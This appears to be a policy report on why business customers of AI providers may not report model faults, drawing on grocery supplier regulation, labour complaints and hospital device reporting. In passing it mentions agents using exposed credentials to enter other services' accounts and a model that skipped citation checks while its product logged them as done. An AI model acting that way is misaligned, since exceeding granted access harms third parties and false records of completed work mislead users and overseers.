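A victim has to notice an attack before it can report one. In late July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and said it was notifying the services' owners. A small company without Hugging Face's detection systems might never have learned of such an intrusion unless OpenAI told it.

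### What made these reports possible

Amazon was probably free to report mainly because it had bargaining power, and Hugging Face mainly because it was the victim. Rivalry and access to other suppliers may also have helped. This is an inference from two unusual cases involving prominent companies, and neither case shows the effect of any one condition separately from the others. Nobody knows how many companies in similar positions found a problem and didn't report it.

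| Condition | Amazon | Hugging Face | Drafting firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining power | Strong: supplies chips and customers | Some: OpenAI was its customer | Almost none |
| Victim of the fault | No | Yes | Partly: its product logged false checks |
| Rivalry with the provider | Some: develops its own models | Some: promotes open models | None |
| Other suppliers | Yes | Yes, including models it runs itself | Not without rebuilding its product |

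A second supplier is the only one of these conditions that a small firm can realistically arrange for itself, and it needs to do so before it reports. Switching can take months, even with enormous resources. Fortune (2026) reported that, about three months after breaking with Anthropic, the US Defense Department announced it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

A small firm that buys its model through a large cloud company might instead be able to rely on that company's bargaining power. It could show the cloud company the fault and ask it to approach the provider or an authority. The cloud company could combine reports from many customers without naming any of them, and the provider would find it very hard to cut that company off. However, the cloud company also earns money from selling the model, so it might prefer a private repair to a report that could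 take the model off the market.

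## Do small suppliers complain about the powerful buyers they depend on?

Many small suppliers don't complain when they have a problem. In a 2026 survey of suppliers to Britain's largest grocery retailers, 32% said they had recently had a problem under the industry's code of practice, but only 8% had raised an issue with a retailer. Food supply is probably the closest well-studied parallel to the drafting firm's position. A small food producer may depend on one supermarket for most of its sales, while the supermarket can usually find another producer.

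### A regulator that hides its sources

The UK Parliament created the Groceries Code Adjudicator in 2013 to enforce rules on how large retailers treat their direct suppliers. The code applies to 14 retailers and covers practices such as late payment and dropping a product without reasonable notice. The Adjudicator can arbitrate disputes, investigate retailers and fine them up to 1% of turnover. The Department for Business and Trade's *Statutory Review of the Groceries Code Adjudicator* (2026) explains that he can open an investigation without a complaint if he has reasonable grounds for suspicion.

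Section 18 of the UK Parliament's *Groceries Code Adjudicator Act 2013* forbids the Adjudicator to disclose anything he thinks might lead someone to believe that a particular person has complained about a retailer. This protects more than the supplier's name, because a product or delivery date can also identify a supplier. The duty has exceptions for consent, certain legal obligations and court proceedings, although the Adjudicator has called it absolute. Even with these exceptions, the duty is much stronger than the AI Act's procedural rules, under which the drafting firm would have to persuade the Commission that its name was confidential.

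Mark White, the Adjudicator, gathers information by email and phone, through an anonymous online platform called Tell the GCA, and from a yearly survey. When he takes a problem to a retailer, he doesn't reveal which suppliers he has spoken to "or even what products they supply", according to Food Manufacture's *Treatment of Grocery suppliers improves for second year running* (2025). In 2024/25 he held 84 meetings with retailers about the code and 15 with individual suppliers.

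This works best when many suppliers have the same problem. Tesco, for example, introduced a fee for suppliers on each unit sold through its website. After the Adjudicator intervened, Tesco confirmed that the fee was voluntary and that it would not penalise suppliers who refused to pay. Every supplier that received the demand knew about the fee, so Tesco would have had trouble working out who had objected.

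Similarly, if a dozen firms had mentioned the skipped citation checks, the AI Office could ask the provider how reliably its model calls tools in long documents, without mentioning legal work. But if the drafting firm was the only customer that had raised the fault with the provider's support team, even a general question might point to that firm.

Arbitration can't hide a supplier's identity from the retailer, because the retailer is the other party. The Adjudicator handled only three new arbitrations between April 2022 and March 2025. The low number could mean that suppliers were afraid of losing business, as charities and trade unions told the Department for Business and Trade, or it could be a good sign, as retailers thought.

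### Twelve years of asking suppliers

The research company YouGov runs the Adjudicator's survey, which asks suppliers about their problems and whether they would report one to him.

| Year | Had a problem under the code | Would report one to the Adjudicator | Reluctant suppliers who feared consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 79% | 38% | See below |
| 2015 | 70% | 47% | – |
| 2022 | 35% | 55% | 42% |
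| 2023 | 36% | 58% | 41% |
| 2024 | 33% | 59% | 42% |
| 2025 | 30% | 59% | 38% |
| 2026 | 32% | 60% | – |

Farmers Weekly's *Four in five suppliers faced problems with retailers* reported that, in the first survey, 58% of suppliers cited fear of retribution as the biggest barrier to raising an issue, and more than 40% thought the Adjudicator would do nothing. The later percentages cover only suppliers who were unwilling to report or unsure, so the apparent fall from 58% to 38% is at best a rough measure of change.

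In 2025, about 41% of direct suppliers were unwilling or unsure. Most of these were unsure, and only 6% of all direct suppliers refused outright. YouGov's *GCA Annual Survey 2025* (2025) gives their reasons, and they could choose more than one:

- 38% believed the retailer would find out and their business would suffer;
- 27% thought they could deal with the problem themselves;
- 18% doubted that the Adjudicator could do anything;
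- 14% didn't know whether the code covered their problem.

Fear therefore affected a substantial minority of the direct suppliers who answered, about 16% (38% of 41%), but more than half of the reluctant suppliers did not mention it.

Suppliers who say they would complain also don't always do so. In YouGov's *GCA Annual Survey 2026* (2026), willingness to report reached a record 60%. But the share of suppliers that had raised an issue with a retailer in the past year fell from 10% to 8%, even though slightly more suppliers had problems. Some may have gone straight to the Adjudicator, or decided the problem was too small to pursue.

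The fear has some basis. The Adjudicator found that 28% of direct suppliers reported a worse relationship after raising an issue in 2025, down from 30% in 2023. The 28% must be a share of the suppliers who had raised an issue, because only 10% of suppliers had raised one with a retailer. That would be about 70 suppliers. A worse relationship could mean anything from unfriendly emails to lost orders, and it may have had causes other than the supplier raising an issue. But nobody has even this much evidence about what happens to AI customers who complain about their providers.

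### What a self-selected survey can show

The Groceries Code Adjudicator invites all suppliers to take part in its survey rather than drawing a random sample, so those with a grievance may be more likely to answer. The most frightened suppliers may not trust even a confidential survey. Farmers Weekly's *Supermarkets ‘committing multiple breaches of groceries code’* reports that 45 of 128 suppliers responded to a follow-up to the 2014 survey, and that the Adjudicator treated the results as only indicative.

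The survey does, however, give a minimum number of worried suppliers, even though its 16% figure can't safely be applied to the whole industry. In 2025 it received 2,584 responses, 2,384 of them from direct suppliers. Of these, 16%, or roughly 370 businesses, said fear might stop them from reporting.

Trends are more informative than the level in any one year if similar suppliers answer each time. The sample has more than doubled since 2015, when FarmingUK's *Suppliers 'afraid' to raise concerns to Grocery Code Adjudicator, says NFU* put it at 1,145, and the number of retailers covered has risen from ten to 14. These changes are unlikely to explain the fall in problems from 79% to 32%, but could easily explain the two-point rise in willingness to report between 2023 and 2026.

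YouGov also interviews 28 suppliers at length each year or so to learn the reasons for their survey answers. Ten of the 28 interviewed in 2025 would not take an issue to the Adjudicator, but that number doesn't measure how common reluctance is, because YouGov's rules for choosing interviewees set "a maximum of 10" for this group. The government's review nonetheless treated the number as a finding.

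The interviews are better evidence of why suppliers hesitate. Each retailer has a Code Compliance Officer who hears suppliers' complaints. One very small supplier had expected to speak to somebody independent, and when they discovered that the officer worked for the retailer, "the anxiety was through the roof". Many suppliers pursued late payments only when they couldn't afford to let the matter go. In terms of the formula for when a report is worthwhile, they waited until the benefit outweighed the risk.

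The survey also shows that complaints pointed to the right company in 2026. That year, 11.2% of Amazon's suppliers had raised an issue with it, while no other retailer's figure was above 3.9%. Suppliers also rated Amazon the worst performer, with only 69% of its suppliers saying it mostly or consistently followed the code, compared with 89% to 98% for the others.

Complaints were less reliable for the other retailers. Suppliers rated Tesco at 96% and the discount chain Home Bargains at 91%, but Tesco's suppliers were more likely to have complained to it (2.4% against 1.4%). An inspector who relied on complaints alone would have ranked Home Bargains above Tesco. Few suppliers complained about either, so the difference in complaint rates may be due to chance, but the survey gives the Adjudicator several hundred opinions on a typical retailer, where complaints would give him a handful.

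### Why did suppliers' treatment improve?

The duty of confidentiality can't fully explain the improvement, because it already applied in 2014, when most suppliers were reluctant to report. Suppliers may have learned to trust it as years passed without leaks. But in 2025, 80% of them knew that the Adjudicator worked confidentially, and about four in ten were still unwilling to report or unsure whether they would.

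Promises by the retailers seem to have added little. In 2021 their compliance officers formally promised to keep discussions with suppliers confidential, and in February 2023 all 14 retailers pledged that suppliers would not suffer for raising issues (NFU, *Groceries Code Adjudicator announces new confidentiality pledge*). Suppliers' willingness to report has barely changed since then, and YouGov concluded from its 2025 interviews that the "no retaliation" assurances were not working in practice. The share of suppliers with problems had already dropped to 62% by 2016 and 35% by 2022, so most of the fall came before the 2023 pledge.

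Direct pressure on retailers is a more plausible cause. They know that the Adjudicator can investigate and fine them, they meet him regularly, and he publishes a ranking of their scores. Several retailers told the government's review that they wanted to move up the ranking. Amazon's score rose from 47% in 2024 to 66% in 2025. His warning that he would investigate may have helped, but he opened the investigation itself, into Amazon's payment delays, only after the score had risen.

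That investigation was his office's first since 2019, and some suppliers thought the long gap showed weakness. Nobody can say how much each measure contributed, because no comparable group of retailers had the code without an Adjudicator. Retailers might also have improved for commercial reasons.

Confidentiality probably helped most indirectly, by making the supplier survey possible. Few suppliers would rate their own customers if those customers could read the answers, and without the answers there would be no ranking. The survey therefore lets the Adjudicator learn from suppliers who would never file a complaint.

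### Europe bans retaliation

EU Directive 2019/633 protects farmers and smaller food suppliers from larger buyers. It lists 16 unfair practices and bans ten of them, including commercial retaliation, in all circumstances. The ban on retaliation covers threats as well as acts, and it protects suppliers that complain to an authority or cooperate with an investigation. National authorities enforce the rules and must protect a complainant's identity. They can also open cases on their own initiative.

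The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Directive (EU) 2019/633 on unfair trading practices* (2025) found that they did so far more often than suppliers complained:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 15 | 178 | 277 | 223 | 693 |
| Cases opened on an authority's own initiative | 172 | 1,393 | 1,113 | 1,306 | 3,984 |

Across the EU, authorities opened nearly six cases themselves for every complaint they received. But Cyprus, Spain, Hungary and Italy accounted for about 90% of investigations, while 13 countries reported fewer than five each. So in much of the EU, a supplier that didn't complain could not rely on the authorities to find the problem.

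Authorities closed 2,462 investigations and found infringements in 754 (about 31%). The Commission didn't separate investigations that began with a complaint from the others, so these figures don't show which kind uncovered more wrongdoing. Inspectors may also find late payments, which leave a record in the accounts, more easily than threats made over the phone.

Even after the ban, 29% of suppliers in a 2024 survey by the Commission's research centre named fear as a reason for not reporting. Around 19% thought unfair treatment was normal in their trade, and another 19% doubted the authority would help. Only about half knew where to complain. The 434 respondents had chosen to take part, so the survey supports the same kind of conclusion as the British one, that fear is common but isn't the only reason suppliers stay quiet.

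Suppliers can't easily rely on a ban on retaliation, because a buyer can usually find another reason for ending a contract. A supermarket that drops a complaining supplier's yoghurt can cite weak sales, just as an AI provider could cite a breach of its usage policy when cutting off a customer who reported it.

#### Complaining through an association

The directive lets producers' organisations complain for their members, so no single farmer has to come forward. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Unfair Trading Practices Directive* (2025) stated that nobody had used this option. That appears to be wrong, because the longer staff evaluation published with it describes a Dutch case against the pig slaughterhouse company Vion in which an organisation representing hundreds of suppliers complained.

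The case also shows why the option is unpopular. The directive protects a supplier only if its turnover is small enough compared with the buyer's, so the Dutch authority had to check the turnover of every supplier involved. Dutch administrative law also requires the authority to disclose the supplier's name when someone reports a violation, which often deters suppliers. Complaining through an association offers little protection if the authority then needs a list of the association's members.

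AI customers have less protection than this. The AI Act gives downstream providers the right to complain about a model, so an association of legal software companies would probably need a member willing to sign the complaint.

Austria's arrangement is more promising. Its Fairness Office examines a supplier's complaint confidentially and passes it to the competition authority only if the supplier agrees, so the supplier can find out whether it has a good case before taking the risk. By contrast, the drafting firm would have to sign the Commission's form before learning whether its complaint was eligible.

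#### The Commission's answer to fear

The Commission concluded that authorities should rely less on complaints and open more cases themselves. It was less sure about anonymous tip-offs. They can help an authority decide where to look, but a buyer with few suppliers may easily guess who sent one, and most people surveyed for the evaluation thought tip-offs were moderately effective at best.

The case for more investigations rests mainly on the experience of authorities and suppliers, because the Commission had no comparison between similar countries with and without such investigations. The Commission also could not confirm that unfair practices had fallen substantially, and about 70% of the 45 farming associations surveyed saw no change. The evaluation may have come too early to detect an effect, because the rules had been applied in all member states only since late 2022 and high inflation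 in those years put pressure on everyone in the food chain.

### Australia adds an anonymous route

Australia began with a voluntary grocery code that bound only the companies that signed it and carried no civil penalties, according to the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2024). The four signatories were Aldi, Coles, Metcash and Woolworths. Since 1 April 2025, a mandatory code has applied to grocery businesses with annual revenue above A$5 billion, currently the same four companies.

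Large grocery businesses in Australia must now make sure that suppliers don't face retribution for using their rights, according to *Mandatory Food and Grocery Code of Conduct comes into effect today* (2025) by the ACCC, the country's competition and consumer regulator. The law firm HWL Ebsworth says the maximum penalty for the most serious breaches is the greatest of A$10 million, three times the benefit gained or, if a court can't determine the benefit, 10% of a year's turnover.

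The ACCC also opened an online portal for anonymous reports. According to Clayton Utz's *Mandatory Food and Grocery Code of Conduct is now in force*, both suppliers and other market participants can use it. This should make suppliers safer, because a supermarket that hears of a report can't assume that a supplier sent it. By contrast, an AI provider that learns of a complaint made through the EU's channel for complaints about AI models knows it came from a firm that builds on a model.

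Australia introduced the penalties and the portal on the same day. If suppliers start to report more, it will be hard to tell whether they do so because they can stay anonymous or because they expect the regulator to act now that it can impose serious penalties.

### Apple closes Epic's account

The closest digital parallel involves a much larger complainant, Epic Games, which makes Fortnite. In 2020, Epic put its own payment system into the iPhone version of the game, in breach of Apple's rules, and Apple removed the game. An American court later found that Epic had broken its contract with Apple and that Apple was entitled to end it. Epic also complained about Apple to the European Commission in 2021.

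The EU's Digital Markets Act then required Apple to allow other companies' app stores on iPhones in the EU. Epic planned to open one and obtained a developer account for its Swedish subsidiary in February 2024. Meanwhile, Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, was publicly attacking Apple's plan for complying with the law. Apple asked him to assure it that Epic would keep to its agreements, judged his short reply inadequate and closed the account in early March.

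Epic published the correspondence on 6 March, the day before Apple's main obligations under the Act took effect. The Commission asked Apple for an explanation. On 8 March Apple agreed to restore the account and said that Epic had now committed to following its rules.

This is better evidence of retaliation than any of the AI cut-offs, because Apple mentioned Sweeney's criticism when explaining why it didn't trust Epic. But Apple also cited Epic's earlier breach of contract, which was deliberate. On the public record, both probably mattered, and nobody can say whether Apple would have closed the account of an equally critical developer that had never broken its contract.

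The quick reversal is easier to explain. The Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms ("gatekeepers") from stopping business users who want to take concerns about legal compliance to public authorities, and the Commission was watching Apple especially closely that week. Epic also had lawyers, money and a famous game. A two-person app developer would have had the same legal right but could not have counted on the same attention, and might have run out of money before anyone examined its case.

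Epic could also go public without much added risk because everyone already knew it was Apple's opponent. Confidentiality would have been useless to Epic, but the drafting firm would have a lot to lose from publicity.

### Where AI customers differ from food suppliers

Supermarkets and AI providers are most alike in that both can hurt a weaker company without saying why. A supermarket can order less from a supplier, and an AI provider can decline to renew a customer's discount.

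But the drafting firm buys from the stronger party, whereas a food supplier sells to it. Directive 2019/633 protects weak sellers from strong buyers but doesn't protect small buyers from strong sellers. Even if lawmakers extended it from food to software, it would not protect the drafting firm.

An AI provider that cuts off a customer loses that customer's fees, while a supermarket that drops a supplier can sell something else from the same shelf. This difference should make the provider a little more careful, though the drafting firm's fees are too small to restrain a large provider by themselves.

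Some AI customers can leave their provider much faster than a food supplier can leave its buyer. The European Commission gives the example of a farmer in a remote area who can sell a perishable product, such as milk, to only one processor. A software firm that has already tested a second model can switch to it. The food surveys are therefore more relevant to firms tied to one model, and an authority that wants early complaints is most likely to get them from firms that can switch.

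Food suppliers and AI customers also complain about different things. A supplier whose invoice is 40 days late has lost its own money and can prove it from its own records. The drafting firm would find its complaint harder to prove, and would have to admit to a defect in its own product. AI customers would therefore probably complain less than food suppliers even if they were equally frightened.

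The survey is the most useful thing for the AI Office to copy. Each year it could ask downstream firms whether a model had changed without warning, whether the provider had kept quiet about a known fault, whether they would report such problems, and how long they would need to switch providers. Publishing scores for each provider would put pressure on the worst without exposing any one customer. The answers would also help the office judge what a lack of complaints means.

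Sampling AI providers' customers would be harder than sampling grocery suppliers, because the providers hold the customer lists and an open invitation would attract rivals as well as customers. The office would also have to leave out answers that describe a fault precisely enough to identify the customer.

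## Do complaints from workers and hospitals point to the worst problems?

Complaints often lead inspectors to real problems, but they can miss problems where people have the most reason to keep quiet. In San Francisco, employers underpaid household workers about twice as often as restaurant workers, yet household workers filed one-twentieth as many complaints per worker. Fear is only part of the explanation, because American hospitals reported almost no faults in medical devices to the regulator in the 1980s, though they have little to fear from the manufacturers.

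### Who complains about unpaid wages?

In their 2005 article *Why Complain?*, David Weil and Amanda Pyles tested how well complaints track violations. Complaints triggered 78% of the 2004 inspections by the Wage and Hour Division, the US agency that enforces federal minimum wage and overtime rules. Weil and Pyles compared each industry's complaints per worker with an estimate of how often employers there broke the rules. They found little overlap between the industries with the most complaints and those with the most violations, according to Galvin, Round and Fine's *A Roadmap for Strategic Enforcement* (2020). A related paper, *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, covers safety law as well as wages and concludes that compliance explains only a small part of the variation in complaints.

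Weil (2010) conservatively estimated in *Improving Workplace Conditions Through Strategic Enforcement* that there were about 130 overtime violations for every complaint. One complaint can bring inspectors to a workplace where the employer has underpaid everybody, so the estimate doesn't mean that the other 129 violations went undetected.

Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) found in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* that 38% of the retail and food service workers they surveyed had experienced a violation. Of those, 26.5% complained, mostly to management, and only 1.4% told a state or federal agency. A regulator that relied only on the complaints it received would know very little about these industries.

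Many workers say they are afraid to complain. In a Los Angeles survey from the UCLA Labor Center (2018), about one respondent in five had a serious problem in the past year but didn't complain. Of these, 59.7% feared losing their job and 31.4% thought complaining would make no difference. Nearly half of those who had complained or tried to organise said their employer had retaliated. Other workers don't see anything to complain about. Yang (2020) found in *Why Don't They Complain?* that only 25% of surveyed Chinese migrant workers who had experienced labour law violations regarded them as violations of their rights.

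### San Francisco's quiet industries

Galvin and colleagues applied Weil and Pyles's method to San Francisco's minimum wage. They took complaints to the city's labour office from 2005 to 2018 and estimated violations from a federal survey of workers. These are six of the industries they compared:

| Industry | Complaints per 10,000 workers | Estimated violations per 10,000 workers | Violations per complaint |
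|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants and bars | 80 | 2,392 | 30 |
| Repair and maintenance | 27 | 526 | 19 |
| Construction | 14 | 677 | 49 |
| Food manufacturing | 5 | 1,471 | 293 |
| Private households | 4 | 5,098 | 1,327 |
| Social assistance | 2 | 1,524 | 811 |

Four industries were among the ten highest for both complaints and violations. That is no more than chance would produce, because the published lists cover only 25 industries, and two lists of ten picked at random from 25 would share four on average. Complaints matched violations better at the low end, where six industries were among the ten lowest for both. So the city could reasonably have inferred from the lack of complaints in publishing or finance that employers there mostly obeyed the law, but the same inference would have been badly wrong for private households.

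These ratios can understate how many workers get help, because one complaint can recover money for many people. In the 2018–19 financial year, the city's office resolved 278 cases under all the laws it enforces and recovered money for 6,845 workers, about 25 per case. If restaurant cases were typical, one complaint for every 30 violations might have brought help to most underpaid restaurant workers. In a household that employs one cleaner, a complaint would help only that cleaner, so the figure of 1,327 probably reflects a real failure to reach people.

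The data also leave out complaints that San Francisco workers made to state or federal agencies, which makes the ratios too high. Errors in the federal survey probably understate violations, which would make the ratios too low. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap as large as the one between restaurants and households.

Galvin and colleagues could not establish why workers in some industries made few complaints. They noticed that industries with many violations but few complaints tended to employ many women and immigrants. Repair and construction were among the ten highest industries for complaints but the ten lowest for violations, and they typically employed more men and had historically been more unionised. Fear could explain this pattern, but so could language, knowledge of the law or having a union official to ask.

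### When complaining became more dangerous

Grittner and Johnson (2020), in *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*, came closer to isolating the effect of fear. They studied Secure Communities, a programme that raised the risk of deportation by having local police share arrested people's fingerprints with US immigration authorities. It started in different counties at different times between 2008 and 2013.

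The programme was not connected to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, which tries to hide complainants' names from employers. But Hispanic workers had reason to doubt that the two were separate. In 2005, immigration agents in North Carolina posed as OSHA officials, called construction workers to a safety meeting and arrested undocumented workers who came.

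Grittner and Johnson compared the change in complaints after each county joined with the change in counties that had not yet joined. They also compared industries with many Hispanic workers to industries with few, since a general change in a county's economy should affect both. Their data covered agriculture, construction and manufacturing from 2003 to 2016.

| Change linked to Secure Communities | Local industries with at least 96 workers | Local industries with at least 500 workers |
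|---|---|---|
| Complaints, all-Hispanic workforce compared with none | −18% | −32% |
| Complaints, most Hispanic fifth compared with the rest | −9% | −14% |
| Serious injuries, all-Hispanic workforce compared with none | +16% | +30% |
| Serious injuries, most Hispanic fifth compared with the rest | +4% | +7% |

The first and third rows are extrapolations, because no industry in any county had an entirely Hispanic workforce. Grittner and Johnson think the estimates for larger industries are closer to the truth, because they could measure the make-up of those workforces more accurately.

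The injuries are the more worrying result, since they should have fallen if workers were complaining less because their jobs had become safer. Inspectors also found more safety violations at workplaces with more Hispanic workers, which suggests that employers took less care once they expected fewer complaints. Neither complaints nor injuries changed in this way at unionised workplaces, which Grittner and Johnson attribute to unions helping workers complain anonymously. Their later version, *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (2021), reached the same main conclusions. The Californian advocacy group Worksafe notes in *Immigration Enforcement Undermines Worker Health and Safety* (2025) that minimum wage violations also rose.

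Grittner and Johnson had no data on the workforce of individual workplaces. They counted complaints only when OSHA inspected, and injuries only when an accident killed someone or put at least three workers in hospital. Fear of deportation may also have made workers less willing to refuse dangerous tasks, which could raise injuries even if employers changed nothing.

The study supports the general claim that people complain less when complaining becomes riskier. It can't show how much AI customers hold back, because these workers feared the government, while the drafting firm fears its supplier. A farm can neglect safety for the one crew that won't complain. An AI provider would find it harder to single out silent customers this way because it usually serves the same model to dependent and independent customers, but it could still neglect whatever only the dependent customers use.

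### When firing a complainant became harder

Most American employers can dismiss a worker without giving a reason, much as Anthropic can end a customer's contract on 30 days' notice. In the late twentieth century, many states adopted an exception that barred employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024) used the states' adoption of this exception to estimate its effect in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*. They found that it reduced injuries substantially and explained 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994.

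The 14% is a share of the decline in the death rate, not a 14% fall in deaths. If the death rate had halved over those years, for instance, the rule would account for seven percentage points of that 50% fall. The rule also protected workers who claimed injury compensation as well as those who complained about safety. An employer that can't fire injured workers for claiming compensation has a financial reason to prevent injuries, even if nobody calls an inspector. So the result is good evidence that protection from dismissal makes workplaces safer, but weaker evidence that it does so by producing more complaints.

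Another study suggests that protection works best for people who can leave. Many states have passed laws against lawsuits that companies bring to silence critics. *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work* (Bozos and colleagues) compared workplaces owned by the same firm in states with and without these laws. Injury rates fell where states adopted the laws, and fell more in industries where workers changed jobs more easily. If AI customers behave similarly, a ban on retaliation would help the drafting firm less than firms that could already switch models.

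Employers also seem to behave worse when workers have fewer alternatives. Equitable Growth's *Strategic enforcement and co-enforcement of U.S. labor standards are needed* estimates that in the years around the 2008 recession, each additional percentage point of unemployment in a state came with a rise of almost one percentage point in a low-wage worker's chance of earning less than the minimum wage. Weaker bargaining power is only one possible cause, since recessions also leave employers short of money.

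### Why hospitals don't report broken devices

Hospitals usually buy devices from many manufacturers, and if a hospital complains about a ventilator, the manufacturer can't normally take it back. If dependence on the manufacturer were the main obstacle to reporting, we would expect hospitals to report freely.

Complaints from workers and hospitals did not point to the worst problems. In the 1980s the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied how hospitals handled problems with ten kinds of medical device. Hospital staff reported only 51% of the problems caused by defective equipment to manufacturers, and almost none to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices (GAO, 1987).

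GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) gives several likely reasons. Of the health professionals surveyed, 53% didn't know the FDA had a reporting system. Hospitals took their own steps to prevent about 85% of the problems from happening again, often by repairing or replacing a part, so they had little to gain from reporting them. They also made 83% of their reports orally and without documentation, which left even manufacturers willing to pass them on with little to send.

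The drafting firm might easily do the same. It could add its own citation check and tell the provider's support engineer about the skipped checks by phone. Its customers would then be safe, but the AI Office would not learn about the problem, even if the firm had never worried about its account with the provider.

In 1990, Congress required hospitals to report problems with medical devices. Reports from manufacturers almost quadrupled between the late 1980s and the early 1990s, but the FDA couldn't tell how many of them had started with a hospital. The GAO concluded in *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) that the system still wasn't giving the early warning Congress had wanted. Representatives of hospitals and manufacturers told the GAO that they didn't know how the FDA used their reports. People have little reason to keep reporting if they never learn what happened to their earlier reports.

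Power morcellators show how serious this can be. Surgeons use them to cut up tissue inside the body, which can spread an undiagnosed cancer. According to The Cancer Letter's *Marcia Crosse*, the FDA had known since 1991 that the devices might spread tissue, but received no reports of harm until December 2013. When it inspected 17 hospitals two years later, the vast majority had not filed timely reports of deaths and injuries from devices. Some doctors may not have connected a later cancer diagnosis with the device. A deployer could have the same difficulty tracing a bad decision to a model several suppliers away.

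Hospitals fail to record many harmful events even in their own incident systems. CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry* cites a 2012 federal report estimating that these systems recorded only 14% of the harmful events that a sample of older and disabled patients experienced in October 2008. That figure covers every kind of harm, not only device failures.

The contrast is imperfect because hospitals may fear lawsuits and staff may fear blame, so fear may have affected the device figures too. The GAO's survey is also 40 years old. But the figures do show that nearly all problems can go unreported even when the supplier has no power over its customers. Leaving reporting to the supplier wouldn't be enough either. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) describes a review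 of 4.4 million reports, which found that manufacturers frequently missed the FDA's 30-day deadline.

### Complaints or inspections chosen another way

If complaints miss so much, a regulator might do better to choose targets at random or from data. American agencies differ in how much they rely on complaints. The federal agency for workplace discrimination relies on them entirely. OSHA plans roughly 60% of its inspections around dangerous industries and hazards, according to Grittner and Johnson, and complaints prompted 19% of all its inspections between 2006 and 2016. Complaints and referrals together prompted slightly more than 40% of inspections in 2019 and 2020, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Better Address Complaints and Referrals for Increased Worker Safety* (2023).

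None of these studies randomly assigned workplaces to either method, so the evidence on which method finds more problems is indirect. It partly favours complaints. Grittner and Johnson found that, on average, workers complained more in places and industries with more serious injuries the year before. This relationship did not hold where many workers were Hispanic, because injuries rose with the Hispanic share of the workforce while complaints fell.

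A rough calculation with the San Francisco figures shows the trade-off. Suppose restaurants and private households employ equal numbers of people, and inspectors can check the pay of 100 of them. If inspectors follow complaints, about 95 checks go to restaurant workers. Assuming 60% of complaints are justified, they find 57 underpaid restaurant workers and three underpaid household workers. If they choose people at random, they find about 12 in restaurants and 25 in households. Following complaints uncovers more violations in total (60 against 37), but random checks find about eight times as many among household workers, who rarely complain.

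Weil therefore recommended using both. He wanted the Wage and Hour Division to investigate more thoroughly when a complaint came from an industry with many violations and few complaints, since many similar violations there probably went unreported. He also wanted it to analyse complaints together. The Division investigated about 340 complaints from hotel and motel workers a year but treated each separately, so it could miss a pattern across hotels with the same brand or manager. The AI Office could similarly group complaints by model. If a law firm reported that a model skipped citation checks, the Office would then ask whether the model also skipped drug checks in hospitals.

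Agencies can also use data to choose targets. The Maine Bureau of Labor Standards, for example, is working with Brandeis University on models that predict which employers are high-risk. A model trained only on past complaints would miss the problems that complaints miss, and would probably rate private households as safe. An agency also needs some random checks, or an independent survey, to find out where complaints mislead it. Whether the AI Office has the powers and staff to check AI models this way is a separate question.

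### How much silence could dependence explain?

Dependence on the provider could greatly reduce the number of complaints while explaining only a small part of the silence. Suppose 100 firms see a fault in a model, and ten would report it if none of them depended on the provider. The other 90 wouldn't bother, wouldn't be sure of the cause or wouldn't know where to write. If dependence stops five of the ten, the authority loses half of its reports, but dependence explains only five of the 95 silent firms. If only five firms saw the fault, at the same rates of reporting, the chance of at least one report would fall from 41% to 23%.

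Halving is a guess, but it is within the range of the evidence. Grittner and Johnson estimate that fear of deportation cut complaints by up to about a third, while direct questioning missed about three-quarters of the physical and sexual harassment in the Bangladeshi factory. Weil and colleagues found that union membership was associated with eight times as many complaints to government, but unions provide information and practical help as well as protection, so fear can't explain all of the difference. Among British food suppliers reluctant to report, 38% mentioned fear of the retailer.

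Better figures for AI would have to start with the faults. The AI Office could test a model for a fault, then ask a random sample of the model's business customers whether they noticed it, whether they traced it to the model, whether they knew about the complaints channel, and whom they told. It could exclude firms that never noticed the fault or didn't know about the channel, then compare the remaining firms that had a tested second model with those that didn't. If both groups reported the fault equally rarely, dependence on the provider would be a poor explanation for the low reporting.

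That comparison could still mislead, because a firm careful enough to keep a second model ready may also be more careful about reporting. The office could address this with a randomised trial, offering some downstream firms help with preparing complaints, others the strongest confidentiality the law allows, others both, and the rest neither. If help alone raised reporting among all kinds of firm, paperwork would be a large part of the problem. If confidentiality raised reporting mainly among firms with no second supplier, dependence would be the more likely cause. Serious faults are too rare for such a trial to measure quickly, so the office would have to start with minor ones, such as undocumented changes after an update, which many firms see and most could report at little risk.

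## Can a report stay anonymous when the provider holds the logs?

A reporter can usually stay anonymous if many customers have seen the same fault, but often can't if only one has. Even if the authority never learns the reporter's name, a description of what the model did may let the provider find the reporter's account in its logs. Leaving out details helps protect the reporter but makes the report harder to prove.

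A report is confidential if the authority knows who made it and promises not to tell, and anonymous if nobody knows, including the authority. Confidential reporters have to trust every official who can open the file. Anonymity removes that need, but makes it hard for the authority to tell a worried customer from a rival. The EU's formal complaints channel offers downstream firms only confidentiality.

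### An anonymous route for the engineer

The whistleblower tool that the European Commission opened in November 2025 accepts anonymous reports. It is for people "professionally connected" to the provider of a general-purpose model, or of an AI system that the AI Office supervises. They can attach documents, and they get a secure inbox where they can follow the case and answer the office's questions without giving a name.

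The office also commits to deadlines, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). It confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether it can handle the case, and reports on its actions within three months, or six in exceptional cases. There is no deadline for deciding a formal complaint signed by a firm.

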